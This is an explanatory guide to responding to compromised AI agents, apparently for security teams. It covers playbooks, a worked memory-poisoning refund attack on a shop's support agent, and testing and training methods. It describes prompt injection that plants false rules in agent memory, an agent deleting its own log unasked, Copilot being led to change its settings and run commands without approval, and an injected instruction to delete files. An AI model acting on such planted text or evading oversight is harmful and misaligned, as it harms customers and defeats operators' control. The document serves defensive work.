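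It is also unclear which branch applies to the support agent, because a customer's email is both user input and outside content that the agent retrieves. The playbook calls for suspending one customer's session if the team treats the email as user input, or filtering the email if the team treats it as web content. Neither branch stops refunds or removes a false note from the agent's memory.

The playbook has no steps for revoking credentials, reversing actions the agent has already taken, copying evidence before containment, notifying customers, or deciding when the agent may return to service. The SOC receives the trace for analysis, but the only step after that is to log the incident.

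Other parts of the framework fill some of these gaps. CoSAI's sample playbook for stolen cloud credentials covers revoking keys and notifying regulators and customers. The one for memory poisoning includes steps for sending analysts a snapshot of the memory to examine and then removing the false entries. A team could build a reasonable procedure by combining the three, though it would still have to write the steps for reversing refunds.

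CoSAI presents its samples as examples of CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations), an OASIS format that lets different organisations' software share and run the same playbook. CoSAI lists eight types of CACAO playbook, such as detection, mitigation and remediation, and eight types of step. But the prompt-injection playbook has the type "incident-response" and uses "decision" steps, neither of which is on those lists. A yes-or-no question should be an "if" step, and the choice among three branches should be a "switch" step.

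This doesn't matter to a person reading the playbook as a flowchart, but software that checks playbooks against the CACAO lists would probably reject the playbook, so a team that wants automation has to rewrite it first. CACAO also lets one playbook call another, which would be a tidy way to add the credential and memory steps.

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide*, published in July 2025, covers generative AI applications in general and gives its advice in prose rather than as workflows for software to run. It is better suited to writing the wider response plan, while CoSAI's samples give a team a concrete sequence of steps to criticise and improve. Neither is a finished playbook for an agent that can issue refunds, because the most important steps depend on that agent's tools and on who is allowed to switch them off.

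### The October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA

The most recent US government guidance on AI incidents, ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026, mainly addresses what the agencies call "SI control incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence. In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed and that break the operator's rules or security measures. An incident caused primarily by prompt injection therefore doesn't qualify. The agencies treat the AI system as the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a system or information.

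Some incidents may be both cybersecurity and control incidents. Suppose an attacker tells the support agent to issue a refund, and the agent then deletes its own log, although the attacker never asked it to. The refund is a cybersecurity matter, but the deletion could be a control incident.

The agencies also wrote mainly for organisations that, unlike the shop, train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they say that the practices "may also apply to deployers". gHale (2026) reports in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the guidance focuses especially on models that are not yet deployed and models with reduced safeguards.

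The practices cover five stages:

- Prepare: build technical controls, and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors work and are secure.
- Respond: collect, keep and analyse evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work.
- Report: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

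Several of these ideas also suit a hijacked agent. The agencies recommend a written policy that sets out the response to defined scenarios, with software to enforce it automatically. The shop could have its payment system suspend the agent's refunds after a set number go to the wrong card, without waiting for an analyst to read the alert. The agencies also recommend sending an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway, ideally with a strict list of permitted destinations. They call for severity scoring too, but list it among the areas for future work, so companies still need their own scale.

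Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident response services and would benefit if companies thought official guidance was inadequate. The objection has some merit, though. Under the practices, organisations that run agents should coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for outside reports. But a company that finds someone else's agent in its network needs to know how to cut it off, what evidence to demand from the agent's operator and what to do if the operator doesn't reply.

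A company whose own agent has been hijacked can still use its ordinary intrusion playbooks and SP 800-61r3, NIST's general guide to incident response. Nelson's slides on possible changes to that guide, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), include incidents with AI as the victim or target among those that meet the working definition. This fits the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls for adding AI incident response to existing doctrine (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026).

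Victims have general guidance, but little of it is specific to agents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 people, lists future work that includes updating SP 800-61 and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Until that work is done, each company has to write its own playbook.

### A worked response

At 11:00 one morning, the shop's support agent reads an email with a hidden instruction. As a result, it saves to memory a false note that customers who quote a certain code may have refunds sent to any card they choose. Over the next three hours, the attacker sends more emails that quote the code.

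Some honest customers ask for a refund to a new card because their old one has expired, so the shop's alert fires only when the same card receives two refunds for orders paid for with other cards. That happens at 13:52, minute 0 in the table.

| Minute | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SOC analyst | Sees the alert, opens the playbook and writes down the time |
| 2 | SOC analyst | Opens the trace of the second refund and finds that the agent read the false note just before it called the refund tool |
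| 5 | SOC analyst | Rates the incident as high, because money has gone out and the memory is affected. Calls the incident commander, who orders refunds off |
| 8 | Engineer | Blocks the agent's refunds in the payment system and stops it taking new tickets, but leaves it running. A test refund fails |
| 10 | Engineer and responder | Copy the memory and any open sessions first, then the traces, emails, settings and tool logs, to storage the agent can't change |
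| 12 | Finance | Asks the payment provider to hold the agent's refunds that have not settled |
| 15 | Support manager | Sends waiting tickets to human staff |
| 25 | Responder | Checks that the copies open, then revokes the agent's payment and mailbox tokens and confirms that the old ones fail |
| 30 | Commander | Gives legal staff a one-page summary that separates what the team knows from what it suspects |
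| 35 | SOC analyst | Finds in the memory log that the false note dates from 11:00. Quarantines the note and the email, and searches other mail for the sender, the code and the cards |
| 45 | Four reviewers | Start reading the traces, beginning with tickets that led to a refund |
| 60 | Commander | Reports on losses so far, the number of traces left and when the team will next decide about restarting |

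The engineer stopped the agent's work at 14:00, so the exposure lasted three hours. At 40 tickets an hour, 120 traces need review. If each takes five minutes, the review will take one person ten hours, or four people two and a half hours. Meanwhile, 40 new tickets arrive every hour. If one person can answer eight an hour, the shop needs five more people to keep up, so the playbook should specify where they will come from.

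The commander has reviewers check all 120 tickets, because a sample could miss the ones the attacker misused. If the attacker misused three, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about 42% of the time. Reviewers start with the refunds, because searching the payment records finds refunds to the wrong cards much faster than reading tickets does. They then read everything else, because that search can't find a reply in which the agent gave away another customer's address.

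The figure of 120 also depends on the 11:00 time in the memory log being correct. If the analyst finds an earlier planted email, each extra hour of exposure adds 40 traces and more than three hours of reading. The search for other copies therefore begins before the review.

By late afternoon, the reviewers have found six fraudulent refunds on five cards. The payment provider has held four of the refunds, so the shop loses at most $400. One reply contained another customer's home address. This leak is now the more serious problem, and legal staff have to decide whether to notify the regulator and the customer.

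The engineer restores the memory from a copy made before 11:00. This also removes three hours of genuine notes, which support staff check and add back from the saved evidence. The payment system now rejects any refund from the agent to a card that wasn't used to pay for the order, and a person handles requests to use a different card. The engineer also removes the agent's ability to write refund rules to its memory, because customers' emails should never have been able to change those rules.

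The team then repeatedly replays the original email and several reworded versions on a test copy of the agent. The agent returns to service that evening with new tokens and no access to refunds. The next morning, the commander restores that access, and a person approves each refund for the first week. If about a quarter of tickets lead to a refund, the approver sees around ten requests an hour, which should leave enough time to read each one.

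## Testing the playbook before training people on it

On paper, the online shop's team goes from an alert to blocked refunds in eight minutes. Real staff should test whether they can do that before the training starts, because everyone who trains on a playbook learns any wrong steps in it. For example, analysts drilled on CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection would learn to close any case in which a reworded email got past the text scan.

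Many organisations use their playbooks to teach new staff, who are the least likely to notice that a step is wrong. In a survey for *Do You Play It by the Books?* (Schlette, Empl and colleagues, 2024), 44.7% of respondents gave onboarding as a reason for using playbooks.

### Twelve authors and 24 playbooks

Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2022), in *How Ready is Your Ready?*, followed playbooks from first draft to use in a working security operations centre. They worked with two organisations that guard trade secrets worth millions of dollars and had never used playbooks. Twelve staff, with an average of 10.6 years' experience in digital security, took short introductory lessons and then wrote two playbooks each.

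One playbook followed NIST's 2012 incident guide, the predecessor of SP 800-61r3, which tends to produce detailed text. The other followed Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD), a framework backed by the US government that produces a flowchart. One playbook dealt with someone inside the network guessing passwords, and the other with the misuse of a valid login. Both attacks are familiar, so this was close to a best case for writing a playbook.

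Three outside security executives then rated how likely each playbook was to deal with its attack. The IACD playbooks averaged 2.71 out of 5 and the NIST ones 3.0. The executives judged 11 of the 24 playbooks too thin to use in a real incident, and the more experienced authors did not write noticeably better ones.

Most of the faults were omissions. One playbook relied on a decoy account, where any login suggests a theft, but left out checking whether an administrator had logged in just to keep the account from expiring. Most playbooks lacked some essential information about whom to contact. Four relied too heavily on automation, such as automatically disabling accounts, which could have locked out administrators during an attack. One had its steps in the wrong order, so a responder could have missed information needed later.

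### Three surprise exercises

The researchers picked a top-rated playbook for each attack, and one of the two organisations began using both. Its most experienced defender built the alerts, and staff received a 30-minute introduction and a binder. An insider working with the researchers then staged three attacks without warning anyone. Staff who spotted an attack learned it was an exercise, but not that the researchers were studying the playbooks.

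Stevens and colleagues counted a response as successful if it took less than 140 minutes, roughly the time many attackers need to spread through a network, according to the security company CrowdStrike.

| Exercise | Responder | Time to notice | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019, password guessing | Senior, who wrote the playbook | 10 minutes | Within an hour of noticing |
| | Senior, who built the alerts | 12 minutes | Within an hour of noticing |
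| | Junior | 14 days | About 4 hours after noticing |
| January 2020, misused login | Senior, who built the alerts | Not given | 65 minutes |
| | The same junior | Never; the researchers stopped after 11 days | None |
| March 2020, misused login, after revision | The same junior | 3 minutes | 90 minutes |
| | New employee | 5 minutes | 104 minutes |

The senior staff succeeded, but they mostly credited their own experience. One said that beyond a certain point "looking at the playbook just slowed me down". The other had written the December playbook and still had to search the web for commands it left out.

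The junior analyst had the alert on screen at least 19 times in December without recognising it. The dashboard was new, and the playbook didn't show how an alert differed from normal data. When the analyst finally noticed the attack, they read both playbooks to find out which applied, because neither was clearly marked. A supervisor then rejected three reports for lack of detail. By January the analyst had been away for several weeks and had forgotten much of the playbook. Most of the time was lost before the first step, so better instructions for the later steps would not have saved it.

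The team then rewrote both playbooks for entry-level readers. They added exact commands, click-by-click instructions, clear titles, summaries and a table of contents. When they talked through both attacks as a group, they found that the instructions on communication were still too vague, so they wrote sheets listing who needed to know what at each step. The organisation also encouraged junior staff to ask senior colleagues for help.

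Both junior responders succeeded in March, but results from five people in one organisation can't show which change made the difference. The playbooks, the mentoring and the amount of practice all changed together, and one of the two responders had missed the same kind of attack in January. The new employee's result is better evidence because they had joined only two weeks before, but they had also received fuller training than anyone had in December. The paper lists a fifth participant, in the January exercise, but gives no result for them.

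The failures are more informative than the success because experts had rated these playbooks among the best of the 24, and a junior analyst still could not use them. A year later, the organisation had written seven more playbooks and was using them for monthly training, but it had been too busy to run any more exercises. Its staff may therefore have been training on playbooks with faults like those the first exercises exposed.

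### Borrowed playbooks

A team might hope to save work by downloading a playbook others have already tried. Schlette and colleagues collected 1,221 shared playbooks from 14 sources, including software vendors, public institutions and open-source projects. They also surveyed 147 people and interviewed nine security professionals.

The median shared playbook had 10 steps, and software carried out about 97% of all steps. Only 5.5% acted against a threat, for example by blocking an address or resetting an account. Another 27.5% investigated the threat, and the rest handled data, tickets and the order of the other steps. The collection contains mostly automated steps because much of it comes from companies that sell automation software. Even so, a team that downloads one of these playbooks may find little in it about containment.

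In the survey, 40% of respondents used playbooks from outside their organisation, and all of those respondents had modified them. One interviewee said community playbooks were "either too generic or too specific for certain products". A successful test elsewhere therefore offers only limited reassurance, because the team will train on its own modified version.

The two studies differ on how detailed a playbook should be. The staff in Stevens and colleagues' study wanted exact commands in the playbook. Schlette and colleagues started with the same view, but found that most organisations prefer abstract playbooks and keep the commands in separate tools. Most of their interviewees worked for large multinational companies, which may have more experienced responders to fill the gaps. Either arrangement can work if a junior analyst can quickly find the command for each step. In the shop's playbook,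 the step "block refunds" could link to a page that shows the payment system's settings and the switch to use.

### Should responders improvise?

Attackers look for whatever defenders have not planned for, so the most damaging incident may be one that no playbook covers. A responder following a long procedure may also keep working through the steps after they no longer fit the incident. Schlette and colleagues argue that responding to advanced, persistent attackers requires flexibility, and that some organisations may leave out specifics so that handlers can use their judgement. One of their interviewees said that responders sometimes have to act without explicit permission.

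But improvising well takes experience, and the junior analyst could not fill the gaps in a thin playbook as the senior defenders could. Few people have dealt with many hijacked agents, so even a senior analyst may be closer to the junior's position during such an incident.

A new attack also doesn't always need a new response. The shop blocks refunds in the same place and revokes the same tokens no matter how an attacker words the email to the support agent. Schlette and colleagues point out that playbooks can reduce bias, make decisions more consistent and speed up repetitive tasks.

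A playbook can satisfy both sides if it gives exact steps for containment and evidence but leaves responders more freedom in the investigation. Stevens and colleagues recommend stating the purpose of each task so that responders can use their initiative. Suppose the shop's playbook tells responders to copy the agent's memory before clearing it, and explains that the copy may show when the attack began. A responder whose copying tool is broken then knows to look for another way to save the memory.

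### Evidence from surgical crises

Medicine has stronger evidence that written steps help in an emergency. In a 2013 trial by Arriaga and colleagues, described by Medical Xpress (2013), 17 operating-room teams of anaesthesia staff, nurses, surgical technologists and a mock surgeon managed 106 simulated crises. Each team used checklists in a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory in the other half. Two independent reviewers scored videos of the simulations, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Surgical crisis checklists improve performance during operating room crisis simulations*.

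Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with checklists and 23% without them. Every team did better with them. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, a 2023 study protocol, cites similar results from two other simulation studies. Surgical ward staff missed 10% of critical steps, down from 33%, and intensive care staff completed 9 key tasks, up from 7.

Trained professionals forget steps under pressure, and a written list helps them remember. This is the lesson that carries over best, and it should hold for a responder who has to block refunds, copy a trace and call a lawyer within half an hour.

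Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The simulated crises included severe allergic reactions, haemorrhage and cardiac arrest, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors have good evidence about what to do in these emergencies, whereas a security team could complete every step of an agent playbook and find that the steps were wrong. An attacker might also adapt to get around the response, which a haemorrhage doesn't do. A surgical team is already with the patient when the crisis begins, while the junior analyst took two weeks to realise that there was a crisis. The trial measured missed steps in simulations, so it does not show how many patients the checklists would save.

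The surgical checklists had also been tested themselves. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* cites a 2011 paper on the development and pilot testing of crisis checklists, by a group that included Arriaga. The trial is therefore evidence for carefully prepared checklists, and a security team can't assume its first draft would work as well. Staff may also not use a good checklist. Siddiqui, Ng and colleagues (2019) note in *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance* that people often use such aids inconsistently even when they are available.

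### A test procedure

None of these studies tested a playbook for a compromised AI agent, so an organisation should treat its own as unproven until its staff have tried it. Testing can start with the least demanding check and end with the most demanding, so that the last isn't wasted on faults a careful reader would have caught.

**Expert review.** Someone who has led real incidents and an engineer who knows the agent read the playbook separately. They look for missing tasks, missing phone numbers and steps in the wrong order. They also check that a person makes any decision that could stop a critical service. The playbook fails if either reviewer can name a necessary action that isn't written down, or a step that destroys something a later step needs. The December exercise showed that passing this review isn't enough.

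**Read-through by the least experienced user.** The newest analyst on the rota gets the full set of playbooks and a screen of ordinary alerts with one real trigger among them. The analyst has to find the trigger, choose the right playbook, and point to the screen, command or contact for each step. The author watches without helping. Signs of failure are a missed trigger, the wrong playbook, or a question the page doesn't answer. The author should write down each question, because it shows where the text needs more detail.

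One reader will not find every fault in a playbook. If a fault would trip up one analyst in three, a single reader has a 67% chance of missing it, while the chance that three readers all miss it is about 30%. A small team without three junior analysts can borrow someone from the IT help desk.

**Timed trial on a test agent.** The engineer sets up a copy of the support agent with invented customers and a dummy payment system. The copy may ignore the planted text, so the tester should have a script ready that issues the false refunds and lets the trial go ahead.

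The team should set the time limit beforehand, based on the harm the agent can do. At worst, the support agent can send out $8,000 an hour, so a shop willing to risk $2,000 has 15 minutes from the first false refund to the block. The playbook fails if the responder runs over the limit, a test refund still goes through after the block, an old token still works, or the saved trace is incomplete.

A junior and a senior analyst should do the trial separately. If the senior finishes in time without opening the playbook, the trial has tested the analyst and not the playbook. It also helps to run one attack that the playbook doesn't quite fit, such as one that makes the agent leak addresses in its replies. If a responder blocks refunds and then considers the agent contained, the playbook lacks a step for checking what else the agent can still do.

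The author revises the playbook to fix the faults, then repeats the timed trial with someone who has not seen the earlier version, because the first testers now know the answers. The revision has failed if the new tester gets stuck in the same place or can't find the right step because the playbook has grown too long. Stevens and colleagues warn that too much information can slow a response, and suggest linking to longer instructions kept elsewhere.

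Training can start once a new tester completes the playbook within the time limit. *Requirements for Playbook-Assisted Cyber Incident Response, Reporting and Automation* (Akbari Gurabi, Nitz and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews and discussions with security experts, recommends revising playbooks continuously in response to user feedback. The team should also repeat the timed trial whenever someone changes the agent's tools, credentials or memory, because a command that worked before the change may now switch off the wrong thing or nothing.

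## Choosing real incidents as teaching examples

Once a playbook works, staff need cases to practise on. Some of the best-known stories about hijacked agents have little evidence behind them, and an analyst who learns from one may look for clues that no real attack has left. A grounded example is one whose events and evidence a trainer can trace to a documented incident or a reproduced attack.

### Five kinds of example

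The table ranks examples by how strongly they show that something happened or could happen.

| Kind of example | What has to exist | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated incident | An account from the victim, an investigator or a court, with dates and evidence | Teaching how a response unfolds: who noticed, what they cut off and whom they told |
| Reproduced attack | A record of a second team running the attack on a known version of the product | Reading traces and practising containment |
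| Researcher's demonstration | A description by the people who found the weakness, sometimes confirmed by the supplier | Checking whether the organisation's own agents have the same weakness |
| Composite story | Several real cases merged into one, with a list of which parts came from where | Group discussion, when confidentiality rules out using a single real case |
| Invented story | Nothing | Explaining a mechanism, or rehearsing a decision that no known incident has forced on anyone |

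Only the first two kinds are grounded. A demonstration becomes grounded when someone else repeats it, which the trainer's own engineer can do. In August 2025, for example, a security researcher showed that text planted in a software project could make GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, change its own settings and then run commands without the user's approval. Pustozerova and colleagues list this flaw among those with an official vulnerability number. An engineer who repeats the attack on an unpatched copy in a sandbox gets a full trace to teach from and learns whether the published description leaves anything out.

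A reproduced attack can be better than a real incident for teaching how an attack works. Victims rarely publish the exact text that misled their agent, but an engineer who reproduces an attack has a full record of it. The engineer can also run it 50 times and count how often it succeeds.

Invented stories, such as the contract theft and the online shop's poisoned memory, are also useful because they let a beginner follow an attack from start to finish. The trainer only has to say that they are invented. If a trainer presents one as real and the students find out, they will have reason to doubt the other examples.

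An organisation may already have better material in its own near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that these can be a valuable source of learning. If a filter or an alert employee stopped an attack on the shop's support agent, the shop has the complete trace, knows the systems involved and can teach from the incident without anyone's permission. Pustozerova and colleagues also caution that an incident involving people and agents may have no single true account, so a trainer should record who supplied each part of the story.

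### What research says about learning from cases

Several lines of research bear on how to teach with cases. None of the studies described here involved attacks on AI agents.

The closest match is *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance* (Joung, Hesketh and Neal, 2006), an experiment with 59 experienced firefighters who already led emergency responses and were training for incident command. One group studied cases, based on real events, in which commanders made mistakes with severe consequences. The other group studied the same cases rewritten without the mistakes. The results gave "some support" to the idea that people learn more from others' errors than from their successes. Comparing two groups of about 30 reliably detects only large differences, of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) or more, so the result is a reason to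 prefer error stories, but not a strong one.

Error stories are also harder to find than success stories, because a company describing its own breach has good reasons to leave out its staff's mistakes. A trainer may have to take errors from exercises instead, such as the alerts a junior analyst missed in Stevens and colleagues' study.

We have more evidence about how people learn from their own errors. In error management training, learners work on difficult tasks with little guidance, and the instructor tells them to expect mistakes and learn from them. Keith and Frese's 2008 meta-analysis of 24 studies found an average advantage of 0.44 standard deviations over other training, which means a typical learner in the error group would do better than about 67% of the comparison group. The advantage grew to 0.80 when the test differed in structure from the training tasks, which is encouraging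 for incident response because the next attack will probably differ from the last. But individual studies disagree. In a 2002 experiment by Gully and colleagues, people told to avoid errors did better on a decision-making task by half a standard deviation. Reading about a commander's error also differs from making one, so these figures support practice on a test agent more directly than they support war stories.

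How a trainer arranges the cases may matter as much as which cases they choose. *Learning and Transfer* (Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson, 2003) reports three experiments in which novice negotiators who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same cases separately. With more help making the comparison, they used the lesson more often in a live negotiation. *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner), a related study of teams, found that analysing the cases separately was no better than no training. A 2013 meta-analysis of 57 experiments on comparing cases, by Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, puts the average benefit at about 0.5 standard deviations.

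A training day would probably teach more by comparing two incidents than by going through five famous ones in turn. The trainer could set the stolen contract beside the shop's false refunds and ask what allowed a stranger's words to become an action. The attacks differed in whether they moved a file or money, and in whether they worked at once or through memory. In both, the agent read text from outside and had a tool that could do harm without a person checking. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to help people apply a principle to a new case. They describe the evidence for some alternatives, such as having learners explain an example to themselves, as inconsistent.

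### When worked examples stop helping

A worked example shows a problem and every step of its solution. For the shop, it might be an annotated trace that marks the false memory entry, the refund it led to, and the reasoning that connects them.

Worked examples help beginners because working out every step at once takes more attention than they have to spare. Experienced people already know many of the steps, so checking an explanation against what they know is extra work. In experiments published by Kalyuga and colleagues in 2001, trade apprentices at first learned more from worked examples than from solving problems. As they gained experience, the advantage shrank and then reversed. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect.

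Seniority is a poor guide to who is ready to work through a trace without help. An analyst with ten years' experience doesn't need to be shown how to revoke a token, but may never have looked for a false entry in an agent's memory. To find out who is ready, the trainer can stop the example halfway and ask what comes next. Learners who answer correctly and explain why can work through the next trace on their own.

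### The case against vivid examples

Dramatic stories hold people's attention but distort their sense of how often things happen. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, people overestimated how often dramatic causes of death occur, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated less dramatic ones, such as diabetes and asthma. An analyst who has spent a day of training on hijacked agents may likewise suspect a planted instruction behind every odd refund, when a faulty tool is often the more likely explanation.

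Examples also go out of date. By the time a demonstration becomes famous, the supplier has usually fixed the flaw, and a sentence that fooled a model in 2025 may do nothing to its successor. Some parts of a case last longer than others. The advice to revoke a stolen token will hold for years, but a screenshot of the settings page for doing so may be wrong within months. A trainer can give every example a review date and have an engineer rerun the technical ones on that date.

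Learners may also remember the wrong part of an incident. In *An examination of learning processes during critical incident training*, Neal, Godley and colleagues distinguish between trainees acquiring decision-making skills by learning a rule, and doing so by remembering particular examples and matching new situations to them, either of which may occur. Someone who remembers the stolen contract as "the invoice email" will be suspicious of invoices but not of calendar invitations, which can carry the same planted text.

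Leaving stories out of the training wouldn't remove these problems, because trainees would still hear stories from other people, who may choose the most exciting ones. Rader, Wash and Brooks surveyed non-experts in 2012 and found that most had learned lessons about security from stories told by family and friends. Many said the stories had changed their behaviour, and many had passed them on. The survey relied on people's own reports and didn't measure whether their security improved.

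Trainers should keep vivid cases but teach them alongside duller ones, including ordinary malfunctions and false alarms. They should also tell the class that attacks are more common in the exercise than at work. Comparing a vivid case with a plain one makes students less likely to remember only a striking detail, such as an invoice.

### What the incident counts show

If dramatic cases mislead people about how often each kind of incident happens, a trainer might choose topics by counting incidents instead. The largest recent count produced a surprising result.

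OWASP publishes a ranking of the ten most serious risks in software built on large language models. The ranking depended entirely on expert judgement until the latest edition, for which OWASP (2026) also tested that judgement against recorded incidents. The project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to the software-security company ReversingLabs. Software then sorted the 6,639 that contained enough detail. Articles about the ranking quote both numbers as the count of incidents, so a trainer should resolve the discrepancy before putting either on a slide.

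The experts' votes counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one-quarter, because OWASP's project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the experts' votes.

| Risk | Experts' vote | Incident record | Final rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 |
| Excessive agency: more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | High | High | 3 |
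| Misinformation: wrong output that people or software act on | Near the bottom | Near the top | 7 |

OWASP explains the low count of prompt injections by saying that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP calls this a "defense effect", according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by Invicti, which sells security testing.

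That may be right, but the data can't confirm it. An attack will be missing from a public database whether a filter stopped it, nobody attempted it or nobody noticed it. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that attackers still prefer cheaper methods, which supports the explanation that nobody attempted it.

The third explanation also has a good deal of support. In Li and colleagues' study, 8.6% of participants noticed a hijacked agent after a general warning, and 25% noticed with an interrupting alert. If real users noticed attacks at these rates, and every noticed attack reached a database, ten reports would represent about 116 attacks at the lower rate and 40 at the higher. The true rates are unknown, so neither figure is an estimate of real attacks, but they show how much the number of reports depends on how often users notice attacks.

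The argument about undetected attacks is a reason to distrust a low count, but it doesn't support any particular higher one. A lack of reports is equally consistent with many undetected attacks and with none, so the argument could be used to justify any fear.

Some of the 7,714 "incidents" may have had no victim, because entries in vulnerability databases describe flaws, many of which researchers found before any attacker used them. OWASP's categories also cause trouble for a trainer because they overlap. An email that makes an agent leak a contract could count as prompt injection, excessive agency or disclosure of sensitive information, depending on whether the classifier looks at the cause or the harm. The list also covers language-model applications in general, and OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025.

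So a low count isn't a good reason for a trainer to drop prompt injection. Excessive agency is the safest topic to choose, because expert opinion and the record both support it and because it determines how much harm a successful injection can do. The result for misinformation is a reason to include cases with no attacker. In a hypothetical case from Invicti, a coding assistant invents a flaw and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. An analyst who has practised on such a case is less likely to assume an attacker when an agent behaves strangely.

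### Checking two stories that circulate without sources

Two stories about hijacked agents appear in articles on AI security. In one, an attacker asks a financial firm's reconciliation agent for all customer records that match a pattern. The pattern matches every record, and the agent exports 45,000 of them. In the other, an attacker gradually plants false rules in the memory of a manufacturer's procurement agent until it approves purchases that a person should have checked.

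Both attacks are plausible. To check whether they happened, a trainer traces each article's citations back to someone who saw the evidence, or until the citations run out. Ten articles that all rely on the same earlier article count as one source.

| Check | Reconciliation agent | Procurement agent |
|---|---|---|
| Named victim | None in the usual telling | None in the usual telling |
| Primary document, such as an investigation report, court filing or company statement | None cited in the usual telling | None cited in the usual telling |
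| Records that a real case should have left | Probably notices to regulators and customers, depending on the country and the type of data | Perhaps none, because a company may not have to disclose a fraud against itself |
| How to teach it until a document turns up | As an invented story | As an invented story |

A missing name doesn't prove that a story is false, since victims often ask for anonymity. The reconciliation story is the easier one to check, because someone would normally have to report a leak of that size from a financial firm to a regulator. A trainer can search published breach notices for the year and the figure of 45,000 records. The figure alone isn't evidence that the leak happened, though it makes the story sound documented.

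Official guidance contains similar scenarios, clearly presented as illustrations, such as the procurement agent described by ASD's ACSC and its partners and the travel-booking agent in OWASP's catalogue of threats. Anyone who retells these without saying they are hypothetical is presenting an invented incident as real.

A trainer can still use both circulating stories. The reconciliation case is a good example of a request that looks like routine work, and the procurement case shows why a team should review changes to an agent's memory. But neither belongs in a presentation to executives as evidence of what attacks cost.

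### Where to find documented cases

Pustozerova and colleagues name several public collections of AI incidents and weaknesses. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, and the OECD's AI incident monitor tracks incidents and hazards around the world. The CVE system gives a public number to each known flaw in a product. OWASP also publishes round-ups of exploits, including one for 1 January to 11 April 2026.

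| Source | What an entry describes | Strength for teaching | Weakness for teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack, broken down into techniques | Makes it easy to compare two attacks step by step | Includes researchers' exercises as well as real incidents, so the trainer has to check which is which |
| AI Incident Database | A harm or near miss involving AI, largely from press reports | Gives the consequences for people, and links to the reporting | Many cases have no attacker, and reporters seldom see the logs |
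| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards around the world | Shows trends | Press attention affects the count |
| CVE records | A flaw, the product and the affected versions | Tells an engineer what to reproduce, and whether the organisation runs that version | Doesn't show that anyone used the flaw, and seldom explains the response |
| Reports by victims, suppliers and investigators | One incident in detail | The best source for timelines and decisions | The writer often has a reputation or a product to protect |

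No single source covers everything a trainer needs. A CVE record may identify the version to test, a researcher's article may explain the method, and a victim's report may describe the response. CISA also keeps a catalogue, not limited to AI agents, of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. A CVE record alone leaves open whether a flaw has been exploited.

Incidents involving AI agents may be hard to find. Pustozerova and colleagues say there is no standard for reporting them, so two reports of similar attacks may have few details in common. They also say it is an open question how to determine whether an incident or weakness in one agent applies to others. A trainer can't settle that by reading a report, so if a case involves a different product, an engineer has to try the attack on the organisation's own agent before anyone tells staff that it would work there.

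### Two documented compromises

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites and connect to Salesforce, where many keep customer records. According to Google's Threat Intelligence Group, attackers used stolen Drift tokens between 8 and 18 August 2025 to export data from many Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers then searched the exported data for passwords and cloud keys that would let them into other systems. They deleted records of their search jobs, but the underlying logs survived. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

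The attackers used the chat agent's tokens directly, so they didn't have to deceive the agent. A trainer who presents this case as prompt injection will send analysts to read chat transcripts that contain no sign of the theft. Switching off the chat window would not have helped, because the tokens would still have worked. The lesson is to revoke the token, list everything it could reach, and then look for other secrets in the stolen data. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its access tokens in the data and replaced them all. Its published account is good teaching material because it describes the company's response in order.

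The other case involves Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent. In July 2025, an attacker inserted a malicious instruction into the source code of its extension for a popular code editor. The instruction was to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon Web Services (AWS) traced the intrusion to an access token in its build system that had wider permissions than it needed. AWS had already released the altered extension as version 1.84.0 when it discovered the problem, so it withdrew that version and released a clean one.

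AWS said a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running and no customer's resources were affected. The attacker reportedly said the fault was deliberate. Both accounts fit the facts, and a trainer can give both. The instruction arrived in an official update from a trusted supplier, so a filter on emails and web pages would not have caught it. Responders must be able to find out within minutes which version each developer has installed and how to remove it from every machine.

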